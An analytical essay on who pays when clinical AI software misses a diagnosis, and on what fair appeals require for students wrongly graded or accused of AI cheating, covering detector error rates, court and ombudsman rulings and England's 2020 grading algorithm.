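California legislators tried to stop developers and hospitals from escaping all liability by blaming the doctor. American law recognises a "superseding cause", a later event so important that it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. In the false all-clear case, the developer could argue that a radiologist was supposed to check the scan, so her failure to override the software, rather than the developer's own mistake, caused the injury.

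Assembly Bill 2575, which also contained the protection from retaliation that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have barred defendants from using the radiologist's failure to override the software as a reason to pay nothing. According to Holland & Knight, the ban would have applied to anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the clinical software. The patient would still have had to prove his case against them. On this description, they could also have argued that the software was sound or that the radiologist shared the blame.

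Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered its "solely based on" standard of evidence impractical. He also thought the state's labor commissioner, who would have handled workers' complaints about retaliation, lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. Neither reason is an objection to the rule on superseding causes. Newsom praised the bill's aims and urged legislators to return to the subject, so they could reasonably propose that rule on its own.

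Such a rule would be fair to doctors, since a developer who sells software as an aid to busy clinicians can foresee that some will trust it. But it might make the developer pay even when a doctor ignored an obvious warning, so courts would need the power to reduce the developer's share in that case.

### Who should pay?

Four broad rules could decide who pays, including enterprise liability and a no-fault fund. Under enterprise liability, as considered here, the hospital pays for avoidable harm in its care, and the patient does not have to identify a careless individual. A no-fault fund would compensate patients for certain injuries using money from hospitals, developers or taxpayers.

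| Rule | Rejected flag | False all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician liability | The radiologist or her employer pays if she was careless | The same |
| Enterprise liability | The hospital pays | The hospital pays |
| Strict developer liability | The developer usually pays nothing, because the software worked | The developer pays if the miss resulted from a defect |
| No-fault fund | The fund pays | The fund pays |

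The best reason to hold the clinician liable is that she saw the evidence and made a judgement she can explain. Removing her liability altogether would weaken her incentive to read the scan properly. But she controls only the last step, and Giorgetti and colleagues are right that her share of the liability should be limited by what she could do.

The argument for enterprise liability, which holds the hospital itself responsible, is that the hospital controls most of how the tool is used. It chooses the product, sets the threshold and the workload, and keeps the records. The patient would need to sue only the hospital, which could then try to recover money from the developer under their contract. Small hospitals would suffer most under this rule, because they have too few patients to test software well and little power to negotiate. Some might refuse useful tools because they fear the cost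 of liability.

The Law Commission gives two arguments for strict developer liability, both of which lie behind the 1987 Act. Manufacturers can spread losses through insurance and prices, and patients struggle to prove what went wrong inside a product. Both arguments apply strongly to AI. But a developer has little control over whether a hospital sets a bad threshold or gives a nurse twelve patients. Patients may also struggle to get compensation from a developer, which Phillips notes could be abroad or insolvent.

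A no-fault fund is the most generous option for patients, who would be paid in both versions of the stroke case without years of argument about *Bolam*. They would still have to show that the treatment caused the damage. The main objection is that careless hospitals and developers would pay no more than careful ones unless the fund adjusted their contributions. The fund would also need the power to demand the scan, the log and the radiologist's reasons before it paid, because nobody would have to explain the missed bleed in court.

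## Who answers to a student who was wrongly judged?

When a student is given an unfair grade or falsely accused of cheating, her school, university or exam board has to justify the decision to an appeal panel, an ombudsman, a regulator or a court that checks procedure. She can usually hope for a new decision but not for money, because her loss is seldom easy to value and judges are reluctant to overrule examiners. A patient whose radiologist missed a bleed can at least claim for the brain damage and the cost of his care.

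### Why students rarely win damages

Courts let academics decide whether an essay deserves 58 or 64, since a judge has no better way of telling. *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), from a New York trial court (Supreme Court, Nassau County), restates the usual rule for private universities. Judges have a "restricted role" and ask only whether the university acted arbitrarily and whether it substantially followed its own rules. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, works under a similar limit. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it can't decide whether a mark was appropriate, but it can consider whether the marking process was fair.

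This deference is easy to defend for marks but harder to defend for findings that a student used a chatbot. Whether a student used one is a question of fact, and experience teaching medieval history, for example, doesn't enable a professor to tell whether a student or a chatbot wrote a sentence. Courts still sometimes defer to academics on that question.

A student who proves that the university was wrong still has to show how much money the loss is worth. The boy in the invented case would have the same difficulty proving causation as the stroke patient, because most pupils on the higher mathematics track never become engineers. Even a court willing to compensate him for the lost chance would have to guess what a 13-year-old might earn in his forties.

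Dubai's Court of Cassation refused to award Dh100,000 to a dismissed master's student in October 2026. Ali's *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* explains that he had to prove wrongdoing, actual damage and a direct causal link, and that he failed to prove wrongdoing because the dismissal was lawful. Even the student who won in New York got no refund of his tuition fees. The English ombudsman, the OIA, does recommend payments, but they are modest. Its *System under strain highlighted* puts the total for 2025 at £1.8 million across all kinds of complaint, or about £450 per complaint closed, and most students received nothing.

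### England's grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, ministers cancelled England's summer exams but wanted the year's grades to stay comparable with earlier ones. For each subject, schools sent the exam boards the grade that teachers expected each student to get and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. For A-levels, the exams taken at 18, Ofqual's model then worked roughly like this:

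1. It took the grades that the school's students had achieved in the subject in recent years.
2. It adjusted that spread of grades if the 2020 students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors.
3. It gave out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose a school has 20 chemistry students, and its past results allow for two As. If the teachers expect five students to get an A, the ones they ranked third, fourth and fifth get a B, however well they would have done in the exam. This is because, for a class of this size, the model used only the teachers' ranking, not their grades. Outstanding students at schools with poor past results could be marked down the most.

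The method is unreliable in a class of four, because one unusually good student in an earlier year changes the spread of grades by a quarter. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' own grades for the smallest classes and a mixture of teachers' grades and the method's results for slightly larger ones. That was statistically sensible, but teachers tended to predict generously, so students gained from being in small classes, which are more common in private schools than in state schools.

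The model lowered a large share of the teachers' grades. After several days of protest, the government and Ofqual gave students the teacher's grade if it was higher, but some universities had already filled their courses.

| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Cancel the exams and hold grades close to earlier years | Ministers |
| Design the model, including the exception for small classes | Ofqual |
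| Predict grades and rank the students | Schools |
| Run the model and issue the grades | Exam boards |
| Drop the calculated grades | Ministers and Ofqual |

Ofqual's head and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts within weeks, but the education secretary kept his. He had asked for stable grades, and it is hard to see why he should answer for them less than the officials who worked out how to deliver them. Teachers had no say in how the model used their rankings, but they had to face disappointed students.

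Individual appeals contributed little to the reversal. A student could not appeal just because she would have done better in the exam, and a school that had supplied accurate data had few grounds to appeal either. The students won because the model had harmed a great many of them on the same morning, whereas a student whom a detector wrongly flags for cheating is usually on her own.

### How much a detector's score proves

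AI-writing detectors look for patterns in rhythm, vocabulary and sentence structure that their developers associate with machine-written text. Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through one, and chatbots wrote 100 of them. The detector correctly flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900, or 18 essays.

| | Machine-written | Student's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 18 |
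| Not flagged | 20 | 882 |

The university accuses 98 students, and 18 of them, almost one in five, are innocent. A lecturer who has heard that the detector has a 2% error rate could easily assume that an accused student is 98% likely to be guilty. The share of accused students who are innocent depends on how common cheating is. If chatbots wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would flag 16 of those and about 20 honest ones, so more than half of the accused would be innocent. No university knows how many of its students cheat, so none can work out this share.

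An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. If 200 of the 900 honest students write in a second language and 12 of the 18 false flags fall on them, their risk of being falsely flagged is 6%, seven times that of the other 700. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) cites a substantial body of research showing that detectors are less reliable for non-native English speakers.

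Published figures on detectors' accuracy vary widely. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) cites a Stanford study in which detectors flagged 61% of essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. It also describes an August 2025 order by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, against Workado, a company that had advertised its detector as 98% accurate. The agency put the accuracy at about 53%. GradPilot sells help with application essays, so it has an interest in students distrusting detectors. Neither figure shows how well the current version of Turnitin, the detector in most of the cases below, performs on a particular university's students. The Workado order is still a rare case of a developer having to answer for a detector, though it concerned the company's advertising and not an accusation against any student.

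RNZ (2025) quotes the deputy vice-chancellor of Australian Catholic University as saying that the university dismissed around a quarter of its misconduct referrals after investigation, and immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's AI score was the only evidence. The figure suggests how many referred students a university would punish wrongly, or at least without enough proof, if it skipped the investigation. It is not the detector's error rate, because staff also refer students for other reasons and some guilty students are cleared.

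### What courts have required

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after working with a tutor from the university's support programme. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which gave it 0%. The university's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. The same officer rejected his appeal.

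In January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She relied partly on an email in which the professor encouraged Newby to contest the result and said he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision. She also found that Adelphi had ignored the two other scores, denied Newby the adviser he was entitled to under its rules, and made the appeal meaningless by giving it to the officer who had decided the case.

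According to Newsday, Adelphi had defended Turnitin as reliable and said that the professor also relied on the essay's content and on ten years of marking. The judge did not rule on the detector's accuracy or on whether Newby had used AI. The other two scores were not strong evidence, since his parents had chosen the detectors, but the university had to weigh them before rejecting them.

The University of Minnesota followed a much fuller procedure and won its case. It accused Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, of using AI in an exam in August 2024. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, describes a hearing with exhibits and cross-examination, where Yang had an advocate. The panel pointed to irrelevant sources and missing citations in the exam and to inconsistent testimony, and it trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI-written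 work. It did not rely on detector evidence. The panel expelled Yang, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the decision in February 2026.

The weak part of this evidence is the graders' ability to recognize AI writing. A detector's developer can at least measure how often it flags human writing by mistake, but nobody seems to have tested how often these four graders made the same error. The court found substantial evidence for the panel's conclusion and did not reweigh the evidence, so Yang's expulsion rests partly on the graders' judgment, even though they never had to show that it was reliable.

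The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for education disputes, examined the facts more closely in three rulings in the summer of 2026 on false references of the kind chatbots invent. A marketing student in Groningen had asked ChatGPT to reorganise his finished reference list, and the new version contained errors. He could show an earlier list without them. The university still found fraud, because three sources named in his text were missing from the list and it assumed that AI had made them up. The judge looked for the sources himself and found all three "after a simple search", according to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026). He cleared the student of fraud and said that such carelessness should be dealt with in the mark.

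The other two students lost. Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* reports that a student in Rotterdam had let AI compile her whole bibliography without properly declaring it. A student in Maastricht denied using AI and blamed her errors on incomplete notes, but when she handed the notes to the court, the errors weren't in them. The court found no conclusive proof against her but concluded that fraud was the best explanation. That is hard to reconcile with proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard it set in all three cases.

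The standard of proof at English universities is normally the balance of probabilities. In the example with 98 flags, each accused student is about 82% likely to be guilty, so a panel could convict all of them on the score alone and meet that standard every time. It would also punish 18 innocent people. If the standard were proof beyond reasonable doubt, the panel would need more evidence to convict any of them.

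In the Dubai case, the student argued that detectors were unreliable. The court replied that this did not undermine the other evidence, because an expert had found nonexistent court rulings in his law thesis. An invented ruling is much better evidence than a detector's score, since anyone can check whether the ruling exists. But as the Groningen case shows, you can't tell from it how the error got there.

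A student can also argue that the accusation itself was discriminatory. An undergraduate at the University of Michigan with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders says that her instructor mistook her formal, meticulous style for AI writing. CBS News' *University of Michigan student accused of using AI suing school* reports her allegation that he gave her outlines to an AI and treated the resemblance between its output and her work as proof. If so, the test was circular, because two essays written from the same outline will resemble each other whoever wrote them. *U. Mich. Student's AI Bias Claims Survive In Part* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that a federal judge let her disability discrimination claims proceed in November 2026. No court has yet decided whether she is right.

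### What the English ombudsman has required

In England and Wales, a student who has exhausted her university's own procedures can complain to the OIA, an ombudsman, free of charge and without a lawyer. The OIA's *Casework note* places the burden of proof on the university. The university must tell the student in writing what she may have done wrong and why it thinks so, and show her all the relevant evidence, including any detector report. It must also weigh that report against other information and give clear reasons for its decision. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) and its companion pages contain summaries of how the ombudsman applied these principles.

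| Student | What the university relied on | What the OIA found lacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic student, essay | A detector report, the panel's own reading and a comparison with other essays | Attention to the student's planning, a chance to comment on the comparison, and reasons | Upheld |
| International student, coursework | An oral exam after a Turnitin flag | Evidence shared beforehand, and questions about how the student had worked | Upheld |
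| International student, module assignment | A Turnitin flag, an oral exam and a panel | Drafts, an accurate account of the oral exam, and thought about the detector's reliability | Partly upheld |
| Postgraduate, essay | A Turnitin flag and false references | Reasons for rejecting earlier drafts and the correct sources | Settled |
| Student, dissertation | An admission, notes and the student's answers | Nothing | Not upheld |

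The OIA reports that when the autistic student's university reconsidered the case, it decided there had been no misconduct. The same software had flagged an earlier essay by that student, and the university had accepted then that the flag was wrong. A second flag from a detector that has already misread a student's style adds very little evidence, because the detector may well make the same mistake again.

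Human evidence can be unreliable too. According to the OIA, the panel in the module case recorded that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. In the transcript, the student said only that they had used Google to find synonyms, because English was not their first language. Without a transcript, the misrecorded admission would have been the strongest evidence in the file.

The OIA objected that the university had not explained why the postgraduate's drafts and sources failed to persuade it. It did not say that the student was innocent, and false references may well have been a sign of AI. The dissertation student complained of getting no credit for honesty, but the OIA found the penalty proportionate, partly because an earlier misconduct case had already drawn the student's attention to the rules. An MBA student used a detector against a university, arguing that AI had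 written some of the feedback on a dissertation, and the OIA did not uphold the complaint.

The ombudsman chose these summaries as examples, so they can't show how often universities get such cases wrong. In 2025 it found 61% of all complaints about academic discipline not justified. It also says that its AI casework has not grown rapidly, and that students may be less likely to complain when the penalty is light.

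### The Houston teachers

In every decided case above, the university could investigate without the software. In 2017 a federal court in Texas considered what happens when that isn't possible. Houston's school district rated its teachers partly on value-added scores, which compare pupils' test results with a statistical model's predictions. A private company calculated the scores and kept its software secret. A teacher could lose her job over a low score, and the teachers' union sued.

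The US Constitution forbids public bodies from taking away certain protected interests, such as a teacher's continuing contract, without due process, which includes notice and a fair chance to respond. Houston's teachers knew their scores, but neither they nor the district could recalculate them. If someone had mistyped a number or the code contained a bug, a teacher could not find out. The court therefore allowed the teachers' claim to go to trial. It did not find that any score was wrong, and it rejected a separate argument that the scores were too irrational to use.

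The court also did not order the company to publish its code. The company was entitled to its trade secrets, but the district could not rely on secret code to dismiss people who had no way to check it. The case settled before trial, so there was no final judgment, and a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

A student facing a detector score is in a similar position, since she can't recalculate it either. But due process applies only to public institutions, and courts recognise a protected interest more readily in an expulsion than in a single grade. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, a law firm's note on Yang's separate federal suit, adds that California requires private schools to provide something comparable. The federal judge thought Yang had received due process, because he had detailed notice, an advocate, a full opportunity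 to present evidence and a further review.

The Houston reasoning is strongest where the score is the decision, as with England's calculated grades, and weakest where a panel reaches its finding without the score, as Yang's did. The case of the boy with the dropout score falls in between. His parents could show that he missed school to look after his mother, but they can't check whether 0.71 was the correct score for the data the authority had. In the United States, they would also have to persuade a court that a pupil has a protected interest in a particular mathematics track, which would be difficult.

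### What a fair appeal needs

A student can't contest a detector score she doesn't know about, so the university has to tell her the score, what it measures and how the panel used it. She needs to know what it measures because a score of 100% normally means that the detector attributes the whole text to AI, not that she is certain to have cheated. The rights to an explanation under EU and Colorado law may eventually help, but plagiarism and AI-writing checks on homework seem to fall outside the EU's high-risk list.

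The finding also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the score, such as drafts, a document's editing history, invented sources or a conversation about how the student worked. A second detector is a poor substitute, since it may misread the same style for the same reason. So is an opinion that a lecturer formed after seeing "100%" on the screen. In the example with 98 flags, suppose a review of drafts clears 15 of the 18 innocent students, along with 10 cheats who produced convincing fake drafts. The university then punishes 73 students, three of them wrongly, so about 4% of those punished are innocent instead of 18%. Those three may never save drafts, so a missing draft shouldn't count as proof of guilt.

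Someone new has to decide the appeal. Adelphi's officer would have had to admit his own mistake to grant Newby's appeal, which is hard for anyone to do. The new person must also be free to examine the facts. The judge in the Groningen case needed only a simple search to find what two university boards had missed, and an appeal panel that checks only whether the first panel followed the rules would have missed it too.

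Finally, the remedy has to arrive while it can still help. Newby waited almost 14 months from the rejection of his appeal to the ruling, and the Dubai case took nearly three years from the first accusation. The English ombudsman is faster, at 81 days on average in 2025 according to the OIA, but students have to finish their university's procedure first. About one in seven complaints that year came to it too early, mostly from students who felt they had already waited too long. A university can reduce the harm by suspending the penalty during the appeal, so that a student doesn't lose her place before she wins. If the boy's appeal succeeds after a year on the lower track, it will be of little use unless the school also teaches him the mathematics he missed.

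### The cost of hearing everyone

Universities may reply that they can't give every accused student a hearing. Suppose two members of staff spend an hour with each of the 98 students, which takes 196 hours. If 30 cases remain in dispute and each needs four hours from a panel of three, the panels take another 360 hours. Spread over 1,000 essays, the total of 556 hours is about 33 minutes per essay, which may well be longer than it took to mark each one.

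There are signs of this strain. The University of Cambridge's *OSCCA Annual Report 2024-25* records that its office for student conduct, complaints and appeals grew from the equivalent of 10.1 full-time staff to 13.6 in a year, though much of the office's work doesn't involve AI. The ombudsman's cases cost about £1,700 each, according to Academic Jobs, a careers site.

Hearings also cost students money when they go wrong. Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, a Swedish report that relays The Times of London, says the Newby family spent more than $100,000 contesting a finding whose only penalty was a workshop. Few families could afford that. If Adelphi had asked a second member of staff to spend an afternoon reading the student's evidence and talking to the professor, it might have spared both sides the lawsuit.

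Most accusations don't need a full hearing, provided the consequences are small. The ombudsman considers it good practice to teach rather than punish students for a minor or first offence. A tutor can discuss a doubtful essay with a student in half an hour, and a mistake then does little damage. But this holds only if the university records no finding of guilt. Adelphi gave Newby a light penalty, a workshop, but also a permanent violation report. Its procedure was suited only to the workshop, because a permanent report is a serious matter for a first-year student.

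The serious cases may be few enough to hear properly. Imperial College London's *Use of AI in Academic Misconduct Cases* lists 14 cases in 2024/25, of which the university found 12 proven. It expelled one student and gave three others zero for the whole year. A university of that size can surely afford 14 careful hearings, though these figures may leave out cases that departments settled themselves. The University of East Anglia's *FOI_25-138 Artificial Intelligence and academic misconduct* says the university does not routinely record how many of its misconduct cases involve AI, so it can't tell whether fair appeals would be expensive or how often its AI accusations fail.

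The university also controls how many students are accused. It can set the detector to flag fewer essays, which lets more cheating go unnoticed but leaves more time for each remaining case. It can also switch the detector off and test students under supervision, which costs money but doesn't put honest students under suspicion. If it keeps the detector but drops the hearings to save time, the 18 innocent students lose the chance to defend themselves.

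Individual appeals are impractical when a single formula decides hundreds of thousands of grades, as in 2020. Checking the formula before results day takes far less work, and whoever approves it should have to publish how it treats small classes and unusual students while there is still time to object. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to detectors. If a panel finds that the software wrongly flagged a student because she writes in a second language, the university should reopen the cases of other second-language students the software flagged, without waiting for each to appeal.
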